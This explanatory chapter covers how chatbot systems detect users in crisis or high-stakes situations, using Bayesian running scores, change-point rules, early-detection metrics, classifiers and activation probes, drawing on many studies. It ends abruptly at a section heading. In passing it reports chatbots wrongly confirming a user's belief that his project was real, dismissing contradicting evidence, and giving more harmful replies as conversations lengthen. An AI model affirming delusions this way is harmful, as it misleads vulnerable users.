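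Research on detecting financial danger and grandiose plans is much thinner than research on detecting suicide risk. For suicide, developers can start from a scale that researchers have tested against what patients later did, and psychologists have labelled hundreds of simulated conversations turn by turn. The gambling indicators come largely from betting account data, so they may not work as well on what people type to a chatbot. Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so no one can calculate how often their codes would raise a false alarm. They state that the codes describe their participants and can't be used to classify other people's conversations.

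### Telling ambition from delusion

Many people who start companies also show the signs of a grandiose plan. They often sleep badly, spend their savings, ignore sceptics and try to recruit their friends. Most of their businesses won't change the world, but a founder can be too optimistic without being ill.

Moore and colleagues cite the standard American diagnostic manual, which defines delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence. Psychiatrists don't define them by how strange they sound. An AI system could therefore ask Felix what would change his mind. If he says he'll stop unless 200 households sign up by June, he is treating his plan as something that could fail. It is more worrying if he explains every objection as proof that people fear him.

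This test works less well when the chatbot is the user's source of evidence. Nicholls did ask whether his project was real, and ChatGPT wrongly told him that it was. One of Moore and colleagues' participants brought articles and accounts from other people that contradicted the idea of a conscious AI, and the chatbot dismissed them. So a user who keeps asking for reassurance may be in as much danger as one who never doubts.

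A claimed discovery is also weaker evidence of delusion than it used to be. AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, so more people with no mental health problem will probably say they have found something important with a chatbot. Suppose that 700 of a million users are delusional, and that 140 of them claim a mathematical breakthrough. If one in 1,000 of the other users makes the same claim, that adds 999 people, and about 12% of everyone making the claim is delusional. If one in 100 does, the figure falls to 1.4%. These numbers are invented, but the percentage will fall as long as such claims increase by a larger factor among people who are well than among people who are ill. A claimed breakthrough is still concerning when the person has stopped sleeping and talks of being watched, but mostly because of those other signs.

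A better approach is to judge what the person is about to do and whether it can be undone, instead of how unlikely the idea sounds. Under this rule, the chatbot could discuss Felix's theory of cities for weeks without a flag, until he asked for the resignation letter and the message to his friends. Emailing a space agency about seeing the future would score low, since the agency can ignore the email, while putting a pension into an ordinary café on a street that already has six would score high.

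The plan's chance of success affects the stakes less than one might expect. Suppose Felix's friends would put in £40,000 and lose all of it if the plan failed. Their expected loss is £20,000 if the plan has a 50% chance of success, and £39,600 if it has a 1% chance. Once a plan is more likely to fail than to succeed, lowering its chances further less than doubles the expected loss. The amount at stake varies far more, from the price of a web address to a family's home. A system that can't tell a bold idea from an absurd one can therefore still make a useful estimate of the harm.

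The rule produces false positives because people often make decisions that are hard to reverse, such as selling a house, moving abroad or leaving a job. Adults are entitled to take such risks. A useful test is whether anyone else will check the decision first. A mortgage lender will look at a buyer's income, but nobody will review Felix's message before it puts his friends' savings at risk. A flag on such a conversation should mean that the stakes are high, without implying that the user is ill.

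A detector that considers only a user's next action can also miss harm that builds up gradually. Nicholls never had to take one dramatic step. On any given evening he could have stopped, having lost only a little money and a few hours with his family that day. Such a detector might never have flagged him, so it would also need to track the money and family time he had already lost to the project.

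## Adding up evidence across messages and conversations

An AI system can look for signs that a conversation has become high-stakes by judging each message alone, rereading the whole conversation at every turn, or keeping a running score that each new message raises or lowers.

### Three ways to combine signs

Judging each message alone takes the least computation, and it works when a user states the danger outright. It fails for Ruth, whose remark about her sister and question about a dog mean little on their own. Police have made the same mistake. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a British government analysis of domestic homicide reviews. In some cases, each police risk assessment had covered only the incident just reported. In six of the reviews, practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently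 if they had considered the earlier assessments together.

Rereading the whole conversation at every turn lets a detector connect two messages that are far apart, but it takes more computing. In a conversation with 50 user messages, reading each message once means 50 readings, while rereading everything at each turn means 1 + 2 + … + 50, or 1,275. Storing intermediate results can save some of that work.

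A system can update a running score using only the latest message and the previous total. British domestic abuse workers use a simple version, the SafeLives DASH checklist. They normally refer a case to a meeting of several agencies if it has 14 or more "yes" answers. Every "yes" counts equally, however serious it is, so practitioners can also refer a case on their own judgment.

A chatbot receives the earlier conversation along with each new message, so it could in principle combine the signs without a separate detector. Peart and colleagues tested this with three community mental health support workers. They wrote nine scenarios in which a user asks for everyday help over 21 exchanges and gives five cues of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, none of them a crisis by itself. The researchers either put all five cues in the 21st message or spread them through the conversation. They checked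 whether the chatbot's 21st reply met the support workers' standard, which ranged from gently suggesting support to pausing the task.

GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met the standard in 26–59% of conversations when all five cues appeared in one message, but in only 3–6% when the cues were spread across messages. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were 68–97% and 59–87%. Some of the gap may come from where the cues appeared, because the message that held all five was also the one the model had to answer.

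Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, compared three ways of giving a chatbot the same history. They wrote eight scripts in which the risk of suicide rises over five user messages, and ran them on ChatGPT, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao. The table shows how often the chatbots recommended suitable real-world help in time. The last column comes from four other scripts, about users who were very distressed but not suicidal.

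| What the chatbot received | Suitable help in time | Replies that wrongly saw a suicide risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only the current message | 10 of 24 | 7 of 60 |
| All the user's messages in a new chat, with an instruction to consider them together | 21 of 24 | 13 of 60 |
| A normal conversation | 12 of 24 | 11 of 60 |

A normal conversation was barely better than no history. The rebuilt history worked much better, but it left out the chatbot's replies and added an instruction, and the study can't separate the effects of these two changes. Doubao did far worse in normal conversation than with the rebuilt history, while ChatGPT did slightly better. The study used only eight scripts, so these numbers are rough, but they suggest running a separate detector on the user's messages instead of relying on the chatbot to notice. Some classifiers do read the whole history this way.

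### Deriving the score from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule determines how much each message should change a running score. Let C mean that the user is in a crisis, N that the user is not, and E a new piece of evidence, such as a message. Then:

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E)

P(N | E) = P(E | N) × P(N) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), the overall probability of seeing such a message:

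P(C | E) / P(N | E) = [P(C) / P(N)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | N)]

The left side is the odds of a crisis after the message. The first bracket is the odds before it. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely someone in a crisis is to send the message than someone who isn't in one. The probability of a crisis is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

Suppose that 0.15% of users are in a crisis, which gives odds of about 0.0015. Suppose also, using invented ratios, that Ruth's remark about not sleeping is 5 times more likely in a true crisis than otherwise, her question about the dog 8 times, and her remark about her sister 20 times. The remark about her sister is the strongest sign, but alone it raises the probability to only about 3%. All three together multiply the odds by 5 × 8 × 20 = 800, which brings them to 1.2, a probability of about 55%. A detector that judged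 each message alone and flagged anything above 10% would never flag Ruth.

Adding logarithms gives the same answer as multiplying ratios. Ruth's score starts at −6.50, the natural logarithm of 0.0015. Her three messages add 1.61, 2.08 and 3.00, which brings it to about 0.18, the logarithm of 1.2. A message that is more typical of people who aren't in a crisis has a ratio below 1, so its logarithm is negative and lowers the score.

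Developers can estimate a ratio by counting. If a sign appears in 10% of the conversations that experts labelled as crises and in 2% of the others, its ratio is 5. Developers can also get a ratio from a classifier. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of crisis and harmless messages, and its probabilities are accurate on such a mix, a score of 80% gives a ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4.

Small errors in the ratios multiply too. If each of Ruth's three ratios were twice as high as it should be, the correct probability would be 13%, not 55%.

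### Repeated and related signs

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the messages are independent within each group. Among people in a crisis, those who send one of the messages must be no more likely than the rest to send another, and the same must hold among people who aren't in a crisis.

Repetition breaks this assumption. Suppose Ruth mentions three times that she isn't sleeping. Counting each mention in full multiplies the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 and raises the probability from 0.15% to 16%. But anyone who sleeps badly is likely to bring it up again, including the parent of a new baby. If the second and third mentions add no information, the probability should stay at about 0.75%, its value after the first mention.

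There is evidence that signs cluster in this way, at least in what chatbots write. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors for eight chatbot behaviours that could contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships. In DelusionEval, a set of multi-turn conversations, these behaviours appeared together in one reply, and continued into the next, far more often than if they were independent. A running score that treated every detection as independent evidence would therefore rise too fast. The study didn't examine users' messages, but people also return to the same worries.

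The exact solution is to estimate how much more likely each message is in a crisis than otherwise, given everything the user has already written. That takes far more data than counting single signs. A cruder solution is to count each kind of sign once per conversation. Another is to shrink every logarithm, but halving them all would reduce Ruth's probability from 55% to about 4%, although her three signs are quite different from each other. Repetition can also be informative, since clinicians ask how often suicidal thoughts come back. A second mention should therefore usually count, but less than the first.

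Multiplying the ratios can also understate the danger. The two messages from the divorced father planning a perfect last Sunday with his children might each have a ratio close to 1, so their product would also be close to 1, and a detector could find the danger only by reading them together. A system could do both by updating a running score at every turn, which takes little compute, and rereading all the messages together whenever the score starts to climb.

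### Detecting the moment of change

The calculation for Ruth assumes that a user is either in a crisis for the whole conversation or not in one at all, so it can underestimate the risk when the stakes rise partway through. Suppose Ruth first sends 40 ordinary messages, each with a ratio of 0.8, which together divide her odds of being in a crisis by about 7,500. After her three worrying messages, the calculation would put the probability of a crisis at about one in 6,000, lower than for a user who had written nothing.

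The cumulative-sum rule, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 and which factories use to notice when a process goes wrong, avoids this problem:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log likelihood ratio of message t)

The score S starts at zero, and the system raises an alarm when S reaches a set threshold, h. Since S can't fall below zero, later warning signs don't have to offset a long harmless start. The table applies the rule to part of Ruth's conversation, again with invented ratios.

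| Ruth's message | Likelihood ratio | Logarithm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for help with a cover letter | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0 |
| Says she isn't sleeping | 5 | +1.61 | 1.61 |
| Asks two questions about layout | 0.8 each | −0.45 | 1.16 |
| Says her sister would have an easier life | 20 | +3.00 | 4.16 |
| Asks about a font | 0.8 | −0.22 | 3.94 |
| Asks how people find a good home for a dog | 8 | +2.08 | 6.02 |

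With h at 5, the alarm comes at the question about the dog. Lowering h to 4 would trigger it earlier, at the remark about her sister, but would also cause more false alarms for users who aren't in danger. The rule can also catch a slow rise. If every message had a ratio of only 1.5, no single message would look alarming, but the score would pass 5 at the thirteenth.

The score at any point is the evidence from the most suspicious-looking recent run of messages, not a probability. Choosing the worst run exaggerates the danger, so developers have to set h by testing how often harmless conversations reach it.

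Another problem with the rule is that 27 more ordinary messages after Ruth's question about the dog would bring her score back to zero. Some decline is right, because people do draw back from a crisis, but a few questions about fonts don't mean that she has. People in a crisis ask ordinary questions too, so the ratio for such a message should probably be much closer to 1 than 0.8 is. A system can also store the highest score a user has reached. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk, although many had known risk factors such as self-harm.

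Some systems track where a conversation is heading as well as how risky it already is. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025) describes a method that turns the emotional features of a chatbot's replies into a list of numbers. One measure compares the direction of these numbers with a pattern learned from harmful dialogues, and a second calculates how far they are from normal. The second can catch a conversation that stays dangerous without getting worse.

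### Penalizing late alarms

Ordinary accuracy measures give a detector the same credit for an alarm at the third message as for one at the three-hundredth. The organizers of eRisk, a yearly contest in spotting signs of mental health problems in social media posts, therefore use the early-risk-detection error, or ERDE. Losada, Crestani and Parapar (2018), in *Overview of eRisk 2018*, give the cost of each possible outcome for one user:

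| | User at risk | User not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm after k posts | 1 − 1/(1 + e^(k − o)) | 0.1296 |
| No alarm | 1 | 0 |

The error is the average penalty over all users, so lower is better. The number o acts as a deadline, measured in posts. With o set at 5, a correct alarm gets a penalty of 0.12 after three posts, 0.5 after five and 0.95 after eight, which is almost as high as the penalty for never raising it. With o set at 50, the penalty for a correct alarm after eight posts is close to zero.

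The choice of deadline can change which system wins. In the 2018 depression task, the entry with the best score at a deadline of 5 missed many depressed users but quickly flagged those it found. A different team won at a deadline of 50, with much better accuracy. Most entries delayed their decisions, and one waited until the last batch of posts for 725 of 820 users.

Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* that an ERDE score is hard to interpret by itself. In that year's depression task, 102 of 909 users were depressed. Entries that flagged almost everyone scored 0.10 at the deadline of 50, and one that found only 1% of the depressed users scored 0.11. The most accurate entry scored 0.03. It found 94% of the depressed users after a median of eight posts, and 77% of its flags were correct.

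The contest now also reports a measure that multiplies accuracy by speed. For accuracy it uses F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × positive predictive value / (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

The speed factor falls slowly. An alarm at the twentieth post loses only 7% of its value, and one after about 140 posts loses half. This suits Reddit users who post for years, but it's too lenient for a chatbot, because Ruth's whole conversation could be over in 20 messages.

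The penalties would have to change too. The 2018 organizers based the penalty for a false alarm on the share of depressed users in earlier test data, about 13%. At a base rate of 0.15%, the same method would penalize one missed crisis as much as about 670 false alarms. Whether that ratio is reasonable depends on what happens to the people wrongly flagged.

"Early" can also be hard to define. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) describes a contest in which even the low-risk users already had some gambling risk, so the task was to find the moment when a user crossed a critical threshold rather than to spot the first sign. The paper suggests giving each user a separate deadline based on their behaviour. Owen would need his own deadline because a detector should raise the alarm before he takes out the loan, however many messages he has sent by then.

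### What happens in long conversations

Adding up evidence depends on recognizing a sign when it appears, and language models get worse at this as a conversation goes on. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) tested this in a preregistered study, *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*. They took 400 statements that clinicians had checked, some expressing suicidal thoughts and some not, and inserted them into five psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones, at depths from 0 to 200 speaker turns. Forty-nine language models and eight clinicians then judged whether suicidal thoughts were present.

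F1 fell with depth in every family of models. Larger and newer models did better but still declined. The clinicians' average F1 was 0.86 at both 0 and 200 turns, but eight of the nine proprietary models still beat that average at 200 turns. The decline is therefore a good reason to test the best models at the depths where people will use them, but not to replace them with human readers.

The researchers tested twelve of the best models on longer conversations, up to 1,500 turns. The content of the earlier conversation explained the changes better than length alone, and the largest drop came when someone had designed the earlier text to mislead the model. Restating the instructions raised F1 by a median of 0.12 in the therapy transcripts, recovering 89% of the loss, but by 0.08 in the adversarial condition, recovering only 38%. Restating instructions takes little compute, so a detector can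 do it at every turn. The models had to recognize a single statement, though, so the study doesn't measure how well they would combine several weak ones.

A chatbot's own behaviour can also get worse over a conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, an audit in which a language model played users talking to nine chatbots. Each user had one of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as getting approval for a risky plan. The researchers ran each combination three times with each chatbot, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Another model scored every chatbot reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

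The average score rose as conversations went on, and it rose fastest with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. The researchers sorted the conversations into four patterns:

- low risk, with almost no rise
- a gradual rise over many exchanges
- an early rise, soon after the first exchange, that then persisted
- recovery, in which the risk rose and then fell

A system that checks only the last message could confuse a recovery with a conversation that was never risky, and one that keeps only the highest score could confuse a recovery with an early rise that persisted. Telling the four patterns apart requires the score at each turn. The researchers partly chose the number four themselves, because their sorting method produces as many groups as they ask for.

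Weilnhammer and colleagues also replaced the first reply in a conversation to score 7 or more with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than in an unchanged copy. The difference was small, about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, but it was still there five exchanges later. Acting on an early flag can therefore improve later replies as well as the next one.

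The study's design biases these results toward a rise over the conversation, because the model playing the user was instructed to draw out unsafe replies. The model that scored the replies agreed only moderately with clinicians (a correlation of 0.49), although two clinicians agreed even less with each other (0.41). Companies have since released newer versions of most of the chatbots.

Ten exchanges is also short. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) argues that harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, so researchers should check short tests against much longer conversations. The article also warns that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. Such a patient could score zero throughout.

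### Notes that carry over to the next conversation

A running score for one conversation is lost when the user opens a new chat. In May 2026, OpenAI described a partial solution for ChatGPT called safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier context that may matter for safety. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for "a limited time" but doesn't say how long. It distinguishes them from ChatGPT's general memory and doesn't intend them for personalization. Mental health experts helped decide when the system should create a note and how long the model should consider it.

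OpenAI tested the updates on difficult simulated cases in which the risk became clear only over time. Within a single long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved by 39% and 52%, respectively.

OpenAI gave these percentages without base figures, so readers can't tell how often ChatGPT still fails. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 60% to 90% of cases handled well, or from 2% to 3%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, it could also be from 40% to 90%. The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT now handles suicide risk better than threats to others, because the two may have started from very different levels.

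In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could mean that nearly all the notes had small flaws, or that five in six were perfect and one in six got the lowest mark.

A factual error in a note matters more than a misread message because it can affect every conversation until the note expires. In Bayes' rule, a note changes the prior odds for the next conversation. Suppose a novelist discusses a character's suicide, and a note wrongly records the character's suicidal thoughts as the novelist's own. If the note has a likelihood ratio of 20, the next conversation starts at a probability of about 3% instead of 0.15%. One ambiguous message with a ratio of 8 then raises the probability to 19%, compared with about 1% without the note.

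Notes could go wrong in other ways. The system might record a worried roommate as the person in danger, or confuse two people who share an account. A note that was accurate when written might be out of date after the user recovers. If the user repeats an old disclosure in a new chat, the system might count it twice, once from the note and once from the message. Some people object to stored notes on privacy grounds, even when the notes are accurate.

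A note can also leave out something that becomes important only later. If Ruth asks about finding a home for a dog on Monday and mentions her sister on Thursday, the model has to decide on Monday, with only an ordinary question to go on, whether the dog is relevant to safety. Shorter notes make the system depend more on these early judgments.

OpenAI limits this work to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, though it may explore other areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The work doesn't cover money or grandiose plans, so if Felix wrote about his app and his resignation letter in separate chats, the safety summaries wouldn't connect them.

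## Detectors: prompted models, trained classifiers and activation probes

Every method of adding up evidence needs a detector that turns text into a score or a label. Developers can choose from four main designs.

| Design | What goes in | What the software computes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | The conversation so far | Its next reply | A reply, with no separate score |
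| Second model with instructions | The conversation and a request to judge it | How likely each verdict is, or a written judgement | A verdict or probability, sometimes with reasons |
| Small trained classifier | The latest message, usually with the history | The probability of each label, learned from thousands of examples | A label such as "self-harm" |
| Activation probe | The numbers inside the chat model as it reads | A weighted sum of those numbers | A score between 0 and 1 |

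### The chat model alone

Relying on the chat model takes no extra software, but the developer gets no score, so there is no threshold to adjust and no flag to send to a reviewer. A model that can recognize a crisis may also fail to address it in its reply, as Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found.

Some companies add a separate detector as a backup. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes Ash, a mental health chatbot whose chat model is primarily responsible for responding to suicide risk and directing users to a crisis line. An independent classifier reads users' messages at the same time. When it confirms a risk of suicide, the app shows a banner with crisis resources. The classifier has no access to the chat model's replies or internal state, so a mistake by the chat model doesn't directly affect it.

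### A second model with instructions

A developer can also ask a second language model whether the conversation is high-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues did this with six models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families. The models often refused to answer, so the researchers supplied one answer for each verdict and calculated how likely the model was to write each of them. The score is the likelihood of the "high-stakes" answer divided by the sum of the two likelihoods. If the logarithm of the likelihood is −1 for "high-stakes" and −3 for "low-stakes", the score is e^(−1) / (e^(−1) + e^(−3)), or 88%.

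The wording of the instructions can matter a lot, especially for small models. When the researchers told the models to reason in writing before giving a verdict, 77% of the smallest Llama model's answers were unusable, compared with 0.1% of Claude Sonnet 4's.

This design lets a developer change what the model looks for by editing a paragraph of text. It may be the only practical way to start on cases like Owen's gambling or Felix's appeal to his friends, for which hardly any labelled conversations exist.

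### Measuring a detector with AUROC

A detector that produces scores has no single sensitivity, because lowering the threshold catches more high-stakes cases and also flags more harmless ones. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve shows the sensitivity at every possible false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags (one minus the specificity). The area under it has a simple meaning:

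AUROC = P(a random high-stakes case scores higher than a random harmless case)

AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one high-stakes and one harmless message, in which the high-stakes message gets the higher score. Ties count as half. Suppose two high-stakes messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The high-stakes message scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

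The AUROC covers all thresholds, including ones that no company would use. If a company can tolerate flagging only 1% of harmless conversations, the detector's sensitivity at that threshold matters more than its AUROC. The AUROC also doesn't depend on the base rate, so when high-stakes conversations are rare, a detector can have an excellent AUROC and still produce mostly false alarms.

### Small trained classifiers

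A small classifier learns from labelled examples. For *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) trained two for Sword Health, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Real crises are rare, so the researchers wrote roughly 300 scenarios with help from clinical experts and had one language model, GLM-4.6, play a patient while another played a therapist. GLM-4.6 then labelled each of the patient's messages as safe, self-harm or harm to others. It labelled each message five times, and the researchers kept the most common label.

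This produced 5,812 labelled messages, of which 62% were safe. Many of the safe ones mentioned depression or past trauma, or used death as a figure of speech, so the classifier had to learn to distinguish distress from danger. The labelling model was given the whole conversation, while the classifier gets only the messages so far. Labels made with hindsight may help the classifier pick up early signs, but they can also mark a message as dangerous when nobody could have recognized the danger at the time.

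For the test, ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot, and three others labelled 1,134 of the patients' messages. The researchers compared their classifiers with general-purpose safety models from Meta (Llama Guard) and OpenAI (gpt-oss-safeguard), prompted with the same definitions.

| Detector | Parameters | AUROC | False-positive rate at 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
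| MindGuard | 4 billion | 0.981 | 4.1% |
| MindGuard | 8 billion | 0.982 | 3.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 0.970 | 6.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 120 billion | 0.960 | 8.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 0.795 | 82.2% |

Suitable training examples made up for a thirtyfold difference in model size. But only about 42 of the test messages were dangerous, so each one caught or missed changes the sensitivity by 2.4 percentage points. The gap between MindGuard and the larger Llama Guard could be partly due to chance.

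Good results on synthetic examples may not carry over to what people write. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes a small open-source classifier that had an F1 of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples but caught only about 89% of a smaller, handwritten set of indirect and coded cases. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), the smallest version of Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard both had an AUROC of about 1 on synthetic conversations. On conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard still scored 0.997, while Llama Guard fell to 0.695.

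### How an activation probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, that reflect the token's meaning in context. McKenzie and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers and 8,192 activations per token in each layer. Their probe uses the activations from layer 31.

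The version they chose for most experiments, the attention probe, learns two lists of 8,192 numbers, θ_q and θ_v. Multiplying a list by a token's activations a_s, item by item, and adding up the products gives a score. The attention score, θ_q · a_s, determines how much the token counts. The concept score, θ_v · a_s, measures how strongly it points to high stakes. The probe combines them as follows:

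w_s = exp(θ_q · a_s) / Σ_r exp(θ_q · a_r)

f = Σ_s w_s (θ_v · a_s)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

The weights w_s add up to 1, so f is a weighted average of the concept scores. The last line turns f into a score between 0 and 1.

In one of the researchers' examples, the word "jammer" had a high concept score, but the words "research" and "purposes" had the highest attention scores, and the probe rated the message low-stakes. These invented numbers show how that can happen:

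| Token | Attention score | Weight | Concept score | Contribution to f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| "jammer" | 1 | 0.11 | 4 | +0.46 |
| "research" | 3 | 0.84 | −2 | −1.69 |

The total is −1.23, which gives a score of 0.23. A plain average of the three concept scores would have given 0.66.

The researchers estimate that the probe needs about 16,000 calculations per token, while an 8-billion-parameter model processing the same text needs 16 billion, about a million times as many. The probe's figure excludes the computation that produces the activations, because the chat model does that anyway when it processes the message.

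### Training and testing the probe

McKenzie and colleagues trained the probe on about 8,000 synthetic examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations on the same topic, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. In one pair, a teacher discovers that a chemical plant is illegally dumping waste into the sea, and another teacher's students lose interest in a composting project. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation in one of four languages and in a casual, polite, angry or vulnerable tone, keeping the two messages in each pair as similar as possible. It also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped those rated 4 to 7 or with low confidence.

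Matching the pairs didn't remove every verbal clue. A classifier that only counted words still got 88.9% of the training examples right, using words such as "crisis" for high stakes and "whiskers" for low. But it did much worse than the probe on the test sets, so the probe had learned more than vocabulary.

The six test sets came from existing collections:

| Test set | Contents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
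| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations in which users make harmful requests | 2,984 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which an AI system uses software tools | 734 |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 604 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts, many about mental illness | 540 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts written to provoke harmful answers | 1,513 |

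The probe's average AUROC across these sets was 0.916, comparable to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The largest prompted model, Llama-3.3-70B, scored higher, but the paper gives its AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. The researchers conclude that neither the probe nor most of the language models could work alone where a false positive directly affects a user.

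A probe can improve a lot with a few examples from the setting where it will run. Adding 32 labelled examples from the same sources as the test sets, half of them high-stakes, clearly raised the probe's AUROC, and with more examples it overtook the best prompted model. This comparison favours the probe, because the researchers didn't give the language models the same extra training.

The probe made some mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. It rated a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, and changed its rating when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". A dangerous request could score lower if it contained humour or was surrounded by harmless text about a trip to Barcelona.

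On the Mental Health posts, the set most relevant to Ruth, the attention probe did worse than every language model in the comparison, including those with only 1 billion parameters. Some of its false positives were short texts such as "What's the schedule?" Others may have been labelling errors. In one post, the writer said that depression made them want to die, then described a way of venting and thanked people for reading. GPT-4o had labelled the post low-stakes, but a clinician using the Columbia scale would probably have wanted to ask more.

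GPT-4o also labelled the test sets, so a high score partly measures how well the probe matches GPT-4o's labels. The researchers checked 20 examples from each set by hand and agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other (78%). The test was also easier than real use, because they again removed ambiguous cases, where a detector would be most useful. They made half the examples in each set high-stakes, whereas only a tiny fraction are in real use. The texts were short, averaging between 23 and 804 tokens depending on the set, so the test barely measured whether the probe can detect stakes that rise over a long conversation.

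Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, tested simpler probes on posts about self-harm, using four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.92 to 0.97 on a set with clear labels, but 0.70 to 0.82 on one with more figurative language. The probes missed metaphors and references to popular culture, and wrongly flagged mental health campaigns and descriptions of someone else's crisis. A chatbot can be right to flag someone else's crisis, as with the worried roommate. The study probably understates what probes can do, because its probes used only the last token of each post, a design that also did poorly in McKenzie and colleagues' tests.

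### Cascades

A probe uses so little compute that it can screen every message and leave the difficult ones to a larger model. To test such a cascade, McKenzie and colleagues ranked the examples by probe score and sent those nearest the middle to a language model, because they expected the probe to be least certain there. They then averaged the language model's score with the probe's. An 8-billion-parameter model that checked only 40% of the examples did as well as when it read them all.

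Using the larger model to check the middle of the ranking makes sense only because half the test examples were high-stakes. In ordinary use, the messages in the middle would be about homework or recipes, so the larger model would check harmless messages. The researchers don't recommend this rule for real systems.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) instead used two fixed thresholds in a Google DeepMind system that looks for requests for help with cyberattacks. The system treats messages that score below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper threshold as harmful, and sends only the rest to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, this cascade had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Google now uses probes informed by this work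 in Gemini.

The probe's uncertainty is not always a good reason to consult the larger model, which may be wrong too. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, instead measure how much the larger model would help:

v = P_large(correct label) − P_probe(correct label)

One example is a routine, low-stakes report on a wrist scan. The probe put the probability of high stakes at 5%, and the larger model put it at almost 100%, so the value v of consulting the larger model is about 0 − 0.95 = −0.95. The uncertainty rule still sent the report to the larger model, which replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The rule did not send the larger model a question about damaging someone's car, which the probe had confidently and wrongly rated low-stakes.

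The correct label is unknown in real use, so the researchers trained a second probe to predict v from the activations. Using this probe raised the AUROC by 0.04 over the uncertainty rule when the larger model could check 35% of cases. The new rule can also be applied to each message as it arrives, while McKenzie and colleagues' rule requires ranking a whole batch first.

### Probes in long conversations

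An attention probe can miss a short warning sign in a long text. Suppose one token has an attention score of 5 and all the others have 0. That token gets 60% of the weight in a message of 100 tokens, but only 1.5% in a conversation of 10,000. Kramár and colleagues found that an attention probe trained on short texts missed 88% of the harmful requests they placed in very long ones. Those texts contained up to about a million tokens of code, so the effect would be smaller in an ordinary chat.

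They solved this by calculating the weighted average within each run of ten tokens and keeping the highest average. The new probe was also trained only on short texts, but it missed just 3% of the same requests. Training an attention probe on long texts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

Looking for the worst passage works well when a single request is dangerous, but Ruth never makes such a request. The activations for her question about the dog reflect what she wrote earlier, so a probe might still detect the connection, but the evidence for this is weak. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, probes that used the highest-scoring passage generally did worse than those that averaged over the whole text. When Kramár and colleagues tested conversations that gradually turned malicious, their chosen probe missed 26% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%.

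### Sword Health's three-part system

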